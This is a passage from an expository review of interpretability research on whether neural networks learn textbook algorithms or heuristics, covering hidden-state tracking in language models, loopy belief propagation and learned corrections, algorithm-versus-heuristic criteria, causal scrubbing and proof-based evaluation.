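Language models trained on ordinary text can also predict these sequences when given a long enough example, without further training. They get no header, so they have to work out the probabilities from the tokens alone. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the method these models use. They gave sequences from 75 four-state hidden Markov models to 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and compared the language models' predictions with those of four kinds of algorithm. For the upper limit on performance, they used an observer that knows the true probabilities and updates exactly.

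| Candidate | How it predicts the next token |
|---|---|
| Baum–Welch | Alternates between estimating the hidden states and re-estimating the model's probabilities |
| Spectral | Builds an update matrix for each token from counts of single tokens, pairs and triples, then updates a belief recursively |
| Linear n-gram | Adds up a fitted weight for each of the last n tokens |
| Non-linear n-gram | Uses a fitted weight for each combination of the last n tokens |

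As the sequences grew longer, the language models generally approached the ceiling. No candidate algorithm matched them on every process at every length. The researchers ruled out Baum–Welch because it does well early in a sequence, where the language models improve only gradually. They proved that transformers can in principle run the other three.

They then trained a small transformer, with one layer, one head and 64-dimensional vectors, on a single three-state model. Some of Piotrowski and colleagues' networks were the same size. Its attention concentrated on a few recent tokens, and the weights that turned its vectors into predictions almost equalled those of the best linear n-gram with a window of eight tokens. The additive belief formula also gives each recent token its own contribution, so the formula and the n-gram may describe closely related mechanisms.

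For the language models, they used activation swapping, mainly in Qwen-3-1.7B. They chose pairs of sequences that put an algorithm in different internal states, swapped activations between them, and checked whether the model's prediction moved to what the algorithm predicts for the other sequence. They did this for two kinds of process. In one, the tokens are noisy and the hidden state changes slowly, so a good predictor has to combine many observations. In the other, the latest token is nearly enough to identify the state.

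A bigram rule looks only at the last token. On the noisy process, swapping its state had almost no effect, although probes could read that state easily. On the other process, swapping the bigram state steered the model nearly as well as swapping the exact belief. Swapping the n-gram representation, a linear version with a window of four, had strong effects on both processes. On the noisy process it clearly outperformed the bigram and spectral representations, and by position 64 the model's predictions had settled close to those of the linear n-gram.

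Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn approximations over a finite window instead of performing optimal step-by-step inference, even where using a longer history would give better predictions.

The swaps alone don't establish that the model uses a finite window. The swapped n-gram state consists of the n-gram's scores for the next token, which are closer to the model's output than a belief about hidden states is. Swapping these scores may steer the output without showing how the model reached it. The bigram swaps failed on the noisy process, which counts against this objection because a bigram's state is also a prediction of the next token. But swapping in the exact belief also steered the model on both kinds of process, so the experiment doesn't rule out something closer to exact updating. The better evidence for a finite window comes from the model's outputs, which follow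 the n-gram's predictions.

The study also found that a probe can sometimes read a belief that the model doesn't use. In the early layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe could read the exact belief on the noisy process, but replacing the whole vector at that position didn't have the expected effect on the prediction. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences poorly, a probe could read the belief well, but swapping failed entirely.

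## Graphs with loops, where belief propagation itself is wrong

Belief propagation gives exact answers on trees and chains. When the links between variables form a loop, it still runs but usually settles on the wrong probabilities, so a network that copied it perfectly would make the same errors.

### Counting evidence twice in a triangle

Take three variables, each either +1 or −1, with a link between every pair. A coupling of 0.5 makes linked variables tend to agree, and a field of 0.2 tilts each one towards +1. The probability of a configuration is

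p(x1, x2, x3) ∝ exp(0.5 · (x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3) + 0.2 · (x1 + x2 + x3))

Only eight configurations exist, so the exact answer takes a few lines of arithmetic.

| Configuration | How many | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| All three +1 | 1 | 8.166 |
| Two +1, one −1 | 3 | 0.741 |
| One +1, two −1 | 3 | 0.497 |
| All three −1 | 1 | 2.460 |

The weights add up to 14.338, and the configurations with x1 = +1 account for 10.144 of that. The probability that x1 is +1 is therefore 70.8 per cent, and the same holds for the other two variables.

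For ±1 variables, each message in belief propagation reduces to one number, half the log-odds that the sender's evidence gives to +1. All the messages here are equal by symmetry, and each round updates them by

new M = artanh(tanh(0.5) · tanh(0.2 + M))

The probability of +1 is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2B)), where B = 0.2 + 2M.

| Round | Message M | Probability of +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any messages | 0 | 59.9 per cent |
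| 1 | 0.091 | 68.3 per cent |
| 2 | 0.132 | 71.6 per cent |
| 3 | 0.149 | 73.0 per cent |
| Settled | 0.162 | 74.0 per cent |

After one round, x1's belief reflects the fields of x2 and x3. The resulting 68.3 per cent would be exact if x2 and x3 were not linked. Their link raises the exact probability of +1 to 70.8 per cent. But in the second round, x2's evidence reaches x1 both directly and through x3, and the algorithm treats the two as independent. In the third round, x1's own field returns to it after going around the loop, and the algorithm counts it as new evidence.

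In belief propagation, each message leaves out whatever its receiver sent, so evidence cannot go straight back along the same link. It can still return around a loop and be counted again. Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024), in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, describe this double counting as the reason the algorithm often does poorly on graphs with loops.

The size of the error depends on the graph. With a coupling of 0.3 in the same triangle, the error drops from 3.3 percentage points to 0.7. Long loops do less harm than short ones because evidence weakens at every link. Wi-Fi uses belief propagation to correct transmission errors, on sparse graphs whose loops are mostly long. *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 1999) cites a proof that on graphs with a single loop, the messages settle unless all the probabilities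 are deterministic. The worst cases are "frustrated" graphs, where the couplings conflict. For example, three binary variables may each tend to differ from the other two, but at least two of them must match. With many such conflicts, the messages may oscillate forever.

People have designed repairs by hand, such as generalized belief propagation, which passes messages between groups of variables. Putting the whole triangle in one group would make the answer exact. But someone has to choose the groups, and according to *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs* (2026), no automatic rule yet generally chooses the best ones.

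### Networks that learn their own messages

In *Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks*, Yoon, Liao and colleagues (2019) use a graph neural network to learn the messages. Each node keeps a short vector, sends vectors to its neighbours and updates its own using the ones it receives. One small learned function computes all the messages, so the same network can run on a graph of any shape. The function takes both the sender's and the receiver's vectors as input, so it could in principle discount information the receiver already has.

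The researchers used 13 kinds of graph with nine variables each, from trees to fully connected graphs, and drew 100 random sets of couplings and fields for each kind. That gave 1,300 training models, all small enough to compute exact marginals by listing every configuration. The networks had five numbers per node and passed messages for ten rounds. After training, the researchers froze the weights and tested the networks on new graphs, including some with 16 variables and some with random links.

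On trees, where belief propagation is exact, the networks came close to it. As the number of loops grew, belief propagation got worse much faster than the networks did. On the 16-variable graphs with many loops, the networks' error was more than ten times smaller than belief propagation's. Belief propagation was still more accurate on 16-variable graphs with a single loop. One of the two network designs, the one with a node for each message instead of each variable, did poorly on nearly fully connected graphs of that size. All the methods lost accuracy as the graphs grew.

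So the networks learned something that transfers, but graphs of 16 variables are a modest test. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) compared several methods on problems from a 2022 inference competition. Errors are average distances from the reference probabilities, so 0.077 means 7.7 percentage points.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 0.077 |
| Graph neural network that refines its messages | 0.054 |
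| Generalized belief propagation | 0.051 |
| Belief propagation with learned update steps | 0.041 |
| Cheng and colleagues' network | 0.020 |

The graph neural network has a smaller lead here than in the tests on small graphs, and the hand-designed repair does slightly better.

Cheng and colleagues argue that message passing is the wrong thing to improve. Their network imitates variable elimination, an exact method that removes one variable at a time. Removing x3 from the triangle means summing over its two possible values for each setting of x1 and x2, which gives 3.621 if both are +1, 2.040 if they differ and 2.675 if both are −1. Multiplying these sums into the remaining two-variable model gives 70.8 per cent again, without counting anything twice. The sums form a table that grows exponentially with the number of neighbours the removed variable has, so removing a variable with ten neighbours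 leaves a table with 1,024 entries. Their transformer predicts a compressed version of each table.

On frustrated graphs of 500 variables, belief propagation never converged. The researchers' network had an error of 0.048, compared with 0.105 for the best earlier network. These are the researchers' own figures, and for graphs too large to solve exactly, the reference values are estimates from random sampling. The researchers built the order of steps into the network's design, so the result shows that this structure helps, but not that training would find it.

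### Belief propagation with a learned patch

Garcia Satorras and Welling (2020), in *Neural Enhanced Belief Propagation on Factor Graphs*, kept the textbook algorithm and added a correction. After each round of belief propagation, a graph neural network reads all the messages and revises them:

new message = (message from belief propagation) · s + u

The graph neural network outputs both s and u. Multiplying by s only rescales the message, which makes no difference once the algorithm normalises it. The patch is u, a list of positive numbers, one for each value of the variable. If u is zero, the hybrid is exactly belief propagation. A penalty during training keeps u small.

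Such a patch could correct belief propagation on the triangle. Suppose a variable is about to send the message (0.57, 0.43), which favours +1. Adding 0.096 to both entries and normalising gives (0.56, 0.44), which favours +1 slightly less. If every message is adjusted this way in every round, belief propagation converges to 70.8 per cent, the right answer.

Garcia Satorras and Welling tested the hybrid on grids of 16 variables. In some tests the true model also contained weak links between all pairs of variables, but none of the methods had these links in its input. The table gives the KL divergence from the true marginals, a measure of error that is zero when the two distributions match.

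| Method | No hidden links | Hidden links up to 0.2 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 0.0190 | 0.0711 | 0.2081 | 0.3121 |
| Belief propagation, damped | 0.0055 | 0.0519 | 0.1318 | 0.1961 |
| Graph neural network alone | 0.0141 | 0.0570 | 0.1170 | 0.1659 |
| Hybrid | 0.0091 | 0.0509 | 0.1057 | 0.1697 |

The hybrid beat plain belief propagation everywhere. But with no hidden links, damping did better than any of the learned methods. Damping only blends each new message with the previous one, which can change whether the messages settle but not where they settle. Much of plain belief propagation's error on these grids therefore probably came from messages that were still oscillating after ten rounds, and double counting may explain less of it than one would expect.

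With hidden links, the patch must also correct for the wrong model that belief propagation is using. The same problem arose when the researchers used the hybrid to correct errors in radio messages. The hybrid nearly matched the standard decoder under the kind of noise that decoder assumes, and did better than the decoder when they added random bursts of interference.

If a researcher compared the hybrid's messages with the textbook algorithm's, every one might differ, and those differences would be the reason the hybrid's answers are better. On a graph with loops, a departure from belief propagation therefore isn't a sign of a defect or a hidden purpose. The patch could still do harm, because a correction that improves most marginals could make one less accurate without changing the average error much.

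Researchers can check on small graphs whether the patch moves each variable's marginal towards the truth. Sixteen ±1 variables have 65,536 configurations, so a computer can find the exact marginals by summing over all of them. Belief propagation is already exact on a tree with the right model, so if the patch still changes the answer there, it needs some explanation other than correcting belief propagation's errors.

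### How far anyone has explained the corrections

The simplest and best-understood corrections are the learned weights that neural decoders for error-correcting codes apply to each message. A weight of 1 leaves the message unchanged. *Interpreting Neural Min-Sum Decoders* (Ankireddy and Kim, 2022) compared the learned weights with the number of shortest possible loops in three codes.

| Loops of length four | Average learned weight |
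|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.399 |
| 5,909 | 0.299 |
| 10,122 | 0.263 |

The more short loops a code has, the more the decoder shrinks its messages. In the code with 5,909 loops, the weights also made the messages arriving at a variable less correlated, as one would expect if the weights counter double counting. But these decoders run a simplified version of belief propagation that makes messages too large even without loops, so part of the shrinkage would be needed anyway. The comparison also covers only three codes, which differ in more than their loops.

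Even a correction with an obvious meaning can be a heuristic. In the triangle with a field of 0.2, multiplying each message by 0.84 gives the exact answer, 70.8 per cent. With a field of 0.5, the exact answer is 89.1 per cent and belief propagation gives 90.8. The same weight gives 88.3, which is closer but too low.

Bouttier and colleagues wrote the role of each correction into their algorithm's equations, so nobody has to discover it after training. The algorithm learns two numbers for every variable and two for every link, which is 12 for the triangle. One number per variable shrinks beliefs that loops have amplified, and one per link controls how much of the receiver's own message the sender subtracts. The learned values may still be hard to explain.

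Retuning cannot always correct belief propagation. Pitkow, Ahmadian and Miller (2011), in *Learning unbelievable marginal probabilities*, studied four ±1 variables with a link between every pair. If the coupling is above 0.316, no choice of fields and couplings makes belief propagation settle on the true marginals of both single variables and pairs. Averaging many runs with slightly different settings can recover these marginals, even if every run is wrong. This resembles a bag of heuristics, since only the combined result is correct.

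The corrections in the more flexible networks remain unexplained. Yoon and colleagues hoped that researchers would later look for regularities in what such networks learn, but they didn't examine the internals of their own. Garcia Satorras and Welling measured how much their correction helps but didn't analyse what it computes. Such an analysis is probably feasible for networks this small, since researchers have already recovered a Bellman-Ford circuit from a graph neural network trained on shortest distances.

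### The claim that transformers are Bayesian networks

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the strongest claim in Greg Coppola's preprint *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* were right. Coppola claims that every transformer with sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, performs one round of belief propagation per layer, whatever its weights.

The proof constructs a graph from the network itself. Token positions become the variables, attention weights become the links, and the MLP's weights set how strongly the evidence counts. The network performs belief propagation on this graph because Coppola defined the graph that way, and he calls the proof "definitional". He argues that the proof is still informative because nobody designed transformers to do belief propagation.

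But the theorem holds even for random weights, so we can't learn anything from it about what training produced. The graph also needn't resemble the problem. A transformer answering questions about the triangle could count as running belief propagation on a graph of its own tokens without running it on the triangle. The rounds described in the preprint differ from the standard algorithm too, because each variable collects its neighbours' current beliefs without removing the information it sent them.

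Coppola's second theorem covers weights he constructed by hand, and he proves them exact only for trees. In a third, he proves that a sigmoid network must have those weights if it gives exact answers on every input. Only this theorem could connect the proof to a trained network, but the network he trained used ReLU neurons and its answers were slightly inexact. He concedes that its internal quantities needn't match those in the proof.

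The training test, where the average error was 0.00075, was also very easy. Each problem had two variables and one link, described by a table of four positive numbers. The probability that the first variable is 1 is the sum of two of those numbers divided by the sum of all four. A network with about 5,000 parameters learned to compute this, but the task involves no loops and no chain of messages.

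Coppola ran belief propagation itself, with no transformer, on 500 random loopy graphs of three to six variables. It converged every time, and the average error was never above 0.0036. The error on the triangle with a coupling of 0.5 is nine times larger. His random tables correspond to couplings of around 0.3 in size, as often negative as positive, and four of his five graph shapes had a single loop. Belief propagation does well under these conditions, and the results don't carry over to dense or frustrated graphs.

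The preprint does make testable predictions. If a trained transformer runs the constructed algorithm, each attention head should pick out one neighbour by its index and copy that neighbour's belief to a fixed place in the residual stream. Agarwal and colleagues describe a different mechanism in the small transformers they trained on other inference tasks. In their account, a head in the first layer sets up the possible hypotheses, the middle layers rule them out one after another, and the later layers sharpen the probabilities of those that remain.

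## What the cases share and where they differ

In all seven cases, a network gets most answers right using a method that differs at least slightly from the textbook algorithm. The size of the difference varies a lot, and so does the quality of the evidence for it.

| Task | Textbook algorithm | What researchers found | How they tested it | What stayed unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 113 | Add, then take the remainder | Five waves added together | Ablating frequencies, replacing the logits with the formula | 79 of 512 neurons |
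| Arithmetic in language models | Column methods | Rules about ranges, remainders and digits; numbers on a helix | Ablating neurons by rule, swapping in fitted helices | How the middle layers combine the two numbers |
| Legal moves in Othello | Replay the game, flipping discs | An internal board and detectors for board patterns | Editing the board, ablating neurons | Most of the board computation |
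| Graph search and Sokoban | Step-by-step search | Merged stretches of path; filters that extend and delete routes | Perturbing attention, editing plans | 21 of 96 Sokoban channels, and switches between boxes |
| Inference on trees | Belief propagation | Near-exact marginals, with ancestors readable layer by layer | Unfamiliar trees, probes | What the neurons compute |
| Tracking a hidden state | Update the belief after each token | Fading corrections added up, then bent into the right belief | Comparing geometry; swapping beliefs in other networks | The bending step |
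| Inference on graphs with loops | Exact summation, or belief propagation as an approximation | Learned messages that often beat belief propagation | Error against exact marginals | What the learned messages compute |

For the first four tasks, researchers changed something inside the network and checked whether the output changed as predicted. They didn't do this for trees, and for graphs with loops the evidence is mostly the size of the errors. So in those two cases we know more about how accurate the answers are than about how the networks compute them.

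### Why training tends to produce heuristics

A textbook algorithm may need more sequential steps than the network has layers, as when an eight-layer network tracks a 60-move game of Othello. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines what training does in that situation, using networks that must decide whether a path joins each pair of nodes in a graph. For a simplified transformer without negative weights, the paper proves that each layer can triple the path length the network can handle, so two layers can handle paths of up to 9 links and three layers up to 27.

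Training still penalises the network for missing longer paths, and the network can reduce that penalty by guessing that any two nodes with many links are connected, which is usually true in a random graph. Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new graphs of that kind. They got almost none right when the graph was two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate clusters with every node linked to all the others in its cluster. The chains are only nine links long, so two layers should have been enough.

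When Ye and colleagues removed graphs with paths longer than nine links from the training data, the same kind of transformer handled the chains. A small share of overly long paths did little harm in the simplified version. But training only on very short paths failed, because the networks didn't extend what they had learned to longer ones. The heuristic therefore required both limited depth and many training examples that the network had no way to solve properly.

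Heuristics also reduce the loss earlier in training. A network choosing among 1,000 equally likely answers has a loss of 6.9. A rule that gets only the last digit right leaves 100 candidates and cuts the loss to 4.6, while a component that detects carries doesn't reduce the loss until another component uses the carry. In the connectivity networks, the heuristic and the algorithm both grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, because both help on easy pairs. Nikankin and colleagues found arithmetic rules in the earliest snapshot of Pythia that was competent at arithmetic, and suggest that models may overfit to simple strategies they learn early. This is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by preventing the early rules from forming.

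Spare capacity, which the Othello network may have had, is a third possible explanation. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) offers a direct test. It trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers, which one attention layer can do. Some networks ignored their second attention layer, so removing it changed nothing. Others failed without it, and only these could sort longer lists.

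With numbers up to 256, every network with vectors of length 32 used both layers, and none with vectors of length 80 did. The longer vectors therefore favoured the solution that fails on long lists. That solution is right on nearly everything in the training data and wrong elsewhere. A bag of heuristics has the same weakness, although this solution isn't one in the strict sense.

Random tests of the same networks miss a failure on rare inputs. When 16 numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 256, neighbours in the sorted list are about 15 apart on average, so a run such as 41 to 56 almost never appears. The networks that ignore their second layer can't sort that run, although they score 100 per cent on random lists. In a list of 128 numbers the average gap is only 2, so the same weakness shows up constantly.

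Gatmiry and colleagues found the reverse in networks that find the smallest number in a list. The networks that used both layers did worse on long lists, because they failed when many numbers were close to the minimum. Using more of the network helps only if doing so happens to handle the rare inputs that later become common.

### What pushes the other way

Shrinking the network is less reliable than the sorting result suggests. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks without attention on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and fitted a formula for the time they took to generalise. Doubling the training data made them generalise about four times as fast, and doubling the width about 1.2 times as fast, so the larger networks had a slight advantage. Similarly, *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*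 (2026) studies transformers trained on several number sequences at once and concludes that size alone doesn't determine which tasks generalise.

By Kataria's formula, doubling the weight decay makes generalisation about 1.6 times as fast. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarises a theory of why weight decay helps. In this theory, the pressure to correct errors is far stronger than weight decay early in training, and the network quickly fits its examples. Once few errors remain, weight decay becomes the main force and slowly replaces that fit with one that needs smaller weights. However, in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), networks learning addition modulo 97 generalised only within a narrow range of weight decay and failed both above and below it.

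Weight decay is probably not necessary for grokking, although the modular-addition networks never grokked without some form of regularisation. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, in networks whose weights kept growing. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also finds, in a theoretical model, that delayed generalisation can persist without weight decay.

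Long training helps only if something still pushes the network to change. Gatmiry and colleagues trained their sorting networks for 60,000 steps, long after they had reached 100 per cent accuracy, and many kept the solution that fails on long lists. The starting weights mattered more. In one setting, 26 per cent of the networks learned to use both layers, and raising the initial scale of the second layer's weights from 0.010 to 0.013 increased that share to 100 per cent.

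Better data can also lead to an exact method, even for ordinary arithmetic. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes 46 small transformers trained from scratch on enriched sets of sums and subtractions. Many were more than 99.999 per cent accurate, and interventions indicated that they ran exact digit-by-digit algorithms. Llama3-8B wasn't trained on such data and didn't receive numbers as separate digits, so its use of heuristics doesn't show that transformers can't do column arithmetic.

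Recurrence, in which a network applies the same step repeatedly, removes the limit on depth. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) tested a machine with a finite set of internal states and a spatial memory. It learned from inputs of up to 40 symbols. Of the 30 runs that fitted those inputs, 27 stayed at least 96.9 per cent accurate at every length up to 500. A transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols perfectly fell to chance by length 50. A recurrent network can still fit short inputs and fail on long ones if its state drifts as the input gets longer.

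### When a heap of checks is an algorithm

The contrast between heuristics and algorithms may be less sharp than the cases so far suggest. A reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 reverse-engineering study, objected that any fast parallel computation looks like a collection of local checks. A program that finds legal moves with a few nested loops runs as a long series of small tests, and a parallel machine does those tests at the same time instead of in order.

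Addition is the standard example, because a circuit can add two numbers in a fixed number of stages, however long they are. A column makes a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, and passes one on if they add up to exactly 9. A column receives a carry if some column to its right makes one and every column in between passes it on. For 486 + 517, that comes to six checks:

| Column that may receive a carry | Check | Result |
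|---|---|---|
| Tens | Ones make a carry | Yes |
| Hundreds | Tens make a carry | No |
| Hundreds | Ones make a carry, tens pass it on | Yes |
| Thousands | Hundreds make a carry | No |
| Thousands | Tens make a carry, hundreds pass it on | No |
| Thousands | Ones make a carry, tens and hundreds pass it on | Yes |

Every column to the left of the ones receives a carry, and the answer is 1003. No check depends on the result of another. Two 100-digit numbers need 5,050 checks, and a researcher who found one in a network would see a narrow rule about a few particular columns, much like the rule about A4 in Othello. But all 5,050 follow from the general rule for making and passing on carries, so together they are an algorithm.

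Complexity theorists have a formal version of this requirement. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so a task needs a different circuit for each size. If each circuit could be chosen independently, the circuits could store the answers, even to problems that no program can solve. Theorists call a family of circuits uniform only if a single program can generate all of them.

A list of unrelated rules, such as the range, remainder and digit rules in Llama3-8B, fails this test. Unless somebody finds a shorter description, the only way to describe the computation is to list every rule. Even if the list were right on every sum up to 300, it would not show which neurons a model would need for larger numbers. The helix may provide a shorter description of some of these rules.

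To be useful, a short description must also let someone verify the network's checks, and it must match the checks the network really has. The code that trained Othello-GPT is short, and running it again with the same random numbers would in principle reproduce all 25 million weights, and with them every check. That wouldn't explain why any of the checks is right. A one-sentence rule for legal moves generates every board pattern in Othello, but the network's detectors don't match all of those patterns closely.

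Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looked for such descriptions automatically. They translated small transformers into programs made of simple attention and per-position operations, then removed and simplified parts while the program still matched the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. For networks that handled longer inputs than they had trained on, this often produced a short, readable program, such as one that finds the most common symbol by counting. It didn't for networks that failed on longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues suspect that those networks rely on more tangled mechanisms. Some programs may have stayed long because of the method, however, since it replaces layer normalisation with a linear step that tends to work for the networks that generalise.

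Whether a network follows an algorithm also depends on how detailed the algorithm is. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. One subtracts the smaller number repeatedly, and the other takes the remainder in a single step without specifying how. Every program that follows the first version also follows the second, but some programs follow only the second. McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition is similarly loose, since clock and pizza networks can both follow it while differing in the details.

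A network may also depart from the textbook algorithm without using heuristics, by running another algorithm that nobody intended. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* notes that its models may use formulas equivalent to the intended ones. In the Fibonacci sequence 5, 8, 13, 21, each number is the sum of the previous two, but it is also twice the previous number minus the one three places back (2 × 13 − 5 = 21).

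### From one procedure to pure memorisation

If the length of the shortest useful description separates algorithms from lists, it can also rank the cases in between. Memorisation is at the list end of this ranking. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines it as the limit of zero compression, where the description grows with the number of examples. A lookup table for addition mod 113 has 12,769 entries, while the trained network's formula needs five frequencies and five weights.

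Modular addition is therefore the case closest to a single procedure, although the same network was near the memorising end of the scale early in training. Graph search and Sokoban come next, because every node in graph search repeats one operation, path merging, and the Sokoban network applies the same filters to every square. The Sokoban network isn't at the single-procedure end of the scale because its switches between boxes are unexplained.

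Belief propagation on fixed trees probably belongs with them, though the evidence is weaker. The networks matched the algorithm's losses on trees that broke its assumptions, but nobody has traced the steps they use to do so. The parsers trained on ambiguous grammars belong closer to the heuristic end, because they performed well below the exact algorithm as the grammars became more ambiguous.

Hidden-state tracking falls around the middle of the range between an exact algorithm and a bag of heuristics. A short formula describes attention's part of the computation, but none has been found so far for the MLP's part. The language models that seem to predict such sequences from a window of recent tokens are somewhat further from exact updating.

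Graphs with loops are the hardest case to classify. A network that learns its own messages is compact because it applies the same small function to every link, but that function could contain anything from a simple correction to a collection of special cases. The hybrid is easier to classify because its designers built it as belief propagation with a correction added.

Two parts of the Othello model fall at different points between a single general rule and a list of heuristics. The detectors for legal moves come close to a set that a one-sentence rule could generate. The board computation is closer to a list, if the rule about A4 is typical.

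Of the seven cases, arithmetic in language models is the closest to memorisation, though GPT-J's clock-like addition of small numbers is a partial exception. Nikankin and colleagues place language-model arithmetic between an algorithm and memorisation. Llama3-8B uses about 3,200 important neurons for the 90,601 possible additions of two numbers from 0 to 300, so it doesn't store each sum separately.

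One network can also combine a general method with memorised answers. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had learned a general method and then memorised some wrong answers in their training data. They memorised these answers through small shifts in certain neurons, which the paper calls outlier heuristics. Restoring those neurons' earlier activity removed most of the memorised errors, and the models got every validation example right again.

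## How much of a network an explanation leaves out

The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B has a faithfulness of 0.96, which Nikankin and colleagues take to mean that it accounts for 96 per cent of the model's performance. This score is an average of logits, measured with the rest of the network held at its mean activity and only on prompts that the model answers correctly. It therefore excludes the model's mistakes and can miss some of the circuit's mistakes.

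### What 0.96 measures

Nikankin and colleagues scored the circuit on 100 prompts for each operator. Suppose the fully ablated network scores 0.4 and the highest logit is always 20. A faithfulness of 0.96 then means that the right answer's logit is, on average, 0.48 below the highest. A circuit would get this score if it put a wrong answer 0.48 ahead on every prompt, and so was always wrong, or if it got 95 of the 100 prompts right and put a wrong answer 9.6 ahead on the other five. They report that the circuit does compute the prompts correctly, so the second case is probably closer to the truth, but the score alone doesn't show this.

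Holding everything else at its mean also hides parts that matter only occasionally. For example, a neuron outside the circuit might be inactive on all but one arithmetic prompt in 100,000 and determine the answer on that one. Its mean activity would be almost zero, so fixing it at that value would not change the circuit's score on a few hundred test prompts.

### What random tests can rule out

Testing more prompts rules out rare failures only slowly. If a network fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. With 10,000 tests and a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, that chance is about 5 per cent. A researcher who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below one in a million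 takes about three million tests without a failure. A system that answered a billion questions a day could pass the 10,000 tests and still fail 300,000 times a day.

Othello-GPT makes an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions, so a test on 10,000 random positions would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no illegal moves.

The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Testing ten thousand sums of numbers up to 300 gives no bound for numbers above 300, or for sums chosen because they are hard. The sorting networks, for example, scored 100 per cent on random lists but failed on runs of consecutive numbers.

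An explanation could in principle do better, because a rule derived from the weights also applies to inputs nobody has tried. That works only if the rule is right and the parts of the network it omits can't change the output it predicts. Researchers have developed stricter tests than faithfulness to check this.

### Causal scrubbing

An ablation can show that a component matters, but most explanations also claim that the component responds to one particular property of the input. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test such claims. Researchers replace the component's activity with its activity on a different, randomly chosen input that shares the property. If the component responds only to that property, the network should perform as well after the swap as before. Researchers make these swaps throughout the network at the same time, and parts that the explanation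 treats as irrelevant receive activity from any input.

One of Redwood's test cases was a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A natural explanation is that one part checks whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal, and another checks that no parenthesis closes before one has opened. When the network reads the balanced string `(())`, the first part's activity could be replaced with its activity on `))((`, which has equal numbers, and the second part's with its activity on `(()`, which never closes too early. Both replacement strings are unbalanced, but if the explanation is right, the network should still answer "balanced", because each part gives the same result as it would on `(())`.

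The same test would be demanding for a bag of heuristics. If neuron 12,439 in Llama3-8B responds only to results between 150 and 180, its activity on 226 − 68 should be replaceable with its activity on 300 − 130. A researcher would make such a swap for every labelled neuron at once and check whether the model still answers 158. Nikankin and colleagues' two ablation tests were less demanding because they switched neurons off. A neuron can matter on the prompts that match its label and still carry much more information than the label describes.

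Causal scrubbing gives the whole explanation one score, the share of the network's performance that survives the swaps. Performance is measured by loss, on a scale from the fully scrambled network to the intact one. This scale can make an explanation look better than it is. A confident network has a very high loss when scrambled, because it gives confident answers to the wrong questions. If its loss is 0 when intact and 5 when scrambled, an explanation that recovers 80 per cent leaves a loss of 1, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing between two equally likely answers.

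A few months after publication, one of the method's authors said that explanations were scoring around 20 or 50 per cent, and that "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The author would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored 95 per cent, but at these lower scores it was unclear whether the explanations were mostly right with small gaps or close to useless. The author later wrote that these results had led the team to abandon interpretability research, and that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy. In the author's view, researchers should judge their tools by whether they help with a practical task. Another researcher worried that the method's standard for what counts as a circuit is too strict.

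The test also can't check a claim about a property that only one input in the data has, because there is nothing to swap in. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* argues that it can't separate two hypotheses that give the same output for every input. A reply to that post gives a partial exception. If a hypothesis lays out the separate steps of quicksort but the network runs mergesort, swaps at those steps should damage the network's answers. But the test can't tell the two algorithms apart if the hypothesis treats the whole network as a single step that sorts.

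### Proofs built from explanations

Causal scrubbing still relies on a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy over every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

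The explanation is that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number dominates, and the head then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Deleting the part of the attention calculation that depends on position changed accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

The network has 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the most direct proof runs it on all of them. A shorter proof, by Gross and colleagues, uses the network's structure. For example, the input 7, 12, 50, 20 has a maximum of 50 and ends in 20. They prove that the network must be right on this input if it is right on every input ending in 20 that uses only 50, 20 and 7, and on every input ending in 20 that uses only 50, 20 and 12. So they only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

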